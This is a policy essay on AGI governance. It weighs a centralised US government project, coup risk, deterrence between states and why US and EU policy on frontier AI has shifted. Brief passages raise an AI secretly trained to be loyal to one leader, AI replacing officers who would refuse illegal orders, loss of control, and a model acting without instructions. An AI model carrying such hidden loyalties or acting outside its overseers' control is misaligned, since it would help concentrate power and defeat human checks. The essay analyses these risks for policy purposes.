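Part of the case for putting a government in charge is that it could widen or protect the country's lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that combining American AI projects could speed them up and give the country more time. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that only a government could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that without such protection there would be no lead. He also trusts the state's chain of command more than a chief executive's judgement, because courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have limited American governments for centuries.

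Forethought agrees that a longer lead would give the United States less reason to race, but doubts that a single project would provide one. China might combine its own projects in response and try harder to steal the American model. Even if the lead grew, a government that had justified its project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recounts an example of that kind of justification from 2024, when a US government commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to" AGI.

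Forethought worries more about a coup. With several projects, experts at one company might notice if another had secretly trained its AI to be loyal to a particular leader. A single project would have fewer independent experts watching it and closer ties to the president. Aschenbrenner argues that the US military could already seize power and that institutions prevent it. But one safeguard he names is officers' refusal to follow illegal orders, which would weaken if AI systems replaced many of the officers. A leader planning a coup might also be careful not to lose control of the AI, so preventing loss of control would not necessarily prevent a coup.

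An international AGI project might make states less afraid of one another and concentrate less power in any one of them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible option, but cautions that such a project could make slower and worse decisions than well-regulated companies.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, question whether a government could keep a decisive lead. They argue that states will deter one another from trying to dominate through AI, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat, as Delaney describes it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that a state that feared for its survival could attack a rival's data centres with computer viruses or missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would let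 a rival make its advantage permanent.

If they are right, a long lead could be dangerous. Fear of attack might persuade the leading government to slow down openly, or to hide its progress and finish sooner. The threat would encourage restraint only if rivals could tell a paused project from one continuing in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable, and fear of sabotage could have a similar effect.

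These writers are predicting how officials would behave, and events have already contradicted some of their predictions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. His forecasts about computing and electricity have held up better than his political ones.

### Testing the explanations

At least six factors might explain why governments have been more or less careful. The table shows which of them differed in each of three comparisons. A factor that stayed the same cannot by itself explain a change in policy.

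| Possible cause | Biden in 2023–24 and Trump in 2025 | Trump before and after Mythos | The EU and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | Similar | Similar | Different |
| Rivalry with China | Similar | Similar | Different |
| Party in power | Different | Same | Different |
| Shock from new abilities | Different | Different | Similar |
| Ties to industry | Different | Changed somewhat | Different |
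| Leading developer at home | Same | Same | Different |

Joe Biden required developers to report large training runs, and Donald Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office. American companies were ahead and China was the main rival under both presidents, so neither the lead nor the rivalry explains the reversal well. The change of party is the obvious explanation, but party does not explain all AI policy. Both presidents urged the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and neither required developers to get permission before releasing a model in the periods compared. Republicans in Congress also disagreed with Trump about selling chips to China.

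This comparison cannot separate the effect of the Republican Party from that of Trump himself, or of advisers with close ties to technology investors. Biden also signed his order less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so part of his caution may have been a response to a surprising new technology. Trump had not yet faced a comparable surprise when he withdrew the order.

In 2025 Trump's administration left release decisions to developers, but within three months of the Mythos announcement it was restricting releases. The president, his party and the main rival had not changed, so a Republican government can become more interventionist when a model alarms it.

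But other things had changed besides the new hacking abilities. Officials who favoured some oversight had gained influence over those who opposed it. The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, whose models it forced off the market, and it may have wanted to keep a valuable hacking tool from foreigners. The comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

The break-ins that developers disclosed from July onwards provide a partial check. They were another shock to the same administration, but this time it accepted a voluntary accord. Officials may respond more readily to a tool an enemy could use than to a model that acts without instructions. Intelligence agencies were familiar with the kind of problem Mythos posed, but not with loss of control. The companies' offer to police themselves may also have given Trump an easier choice.

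**The EU and the United States.** The EU imposes binding duties on frontier developers, while the US government relies mainly on their cooperation. One explanation is that the EU can regulate the leading companies without slowing an industry of its own. The events of 2023 support this explanation, because France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules when they had young developers to protect.

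However, the EU and the United States differ in many other ways too. The EU has no army competing with China's, and it regulates many products more strictly than the United States does. Lacking a leading national company is also not enough to produce a law. Britain's only leading company, Google DeepMind, is American-owned, and Britain has still not passed a law.

Having the leading companies at home does not rule out regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, which imposed binding safety duties on frontier developers while the federal government was trying to stop such laws. California does not compete militarily with China, so that rivalry may do more than local industry to discourage federal rules. But California's law mostly requires disclosure, and Democrats govern the state, so party is also a plausible explanation for the difference.

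None of the three comparisons properly tests how the size of a lead affects a government's caution. That would require a government whose lead changed a great deal while its leaders, rivals and knowledge of the risks stayed much the same. The nearest evidence is what leaders did when they felt more confident. Trump twice cited the American lead when resisting restrictions, and China's government pushed harder on AI as its confidence grew. Both behaved less like Armstrong's careful leader than like the state that always wants more capability.

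But Armstrong's formula also predicts little caution from a government with a short lead. If full precautions took two years, the current American lead of three to eight months would give a *D* of about 0.13 to 0.33. With an enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety level no higher than *D*. A state that wanted capability for its own sake would also hurry, so the two theories predict much the same behaviour today. They would differ clearly only if a government were years ahead.
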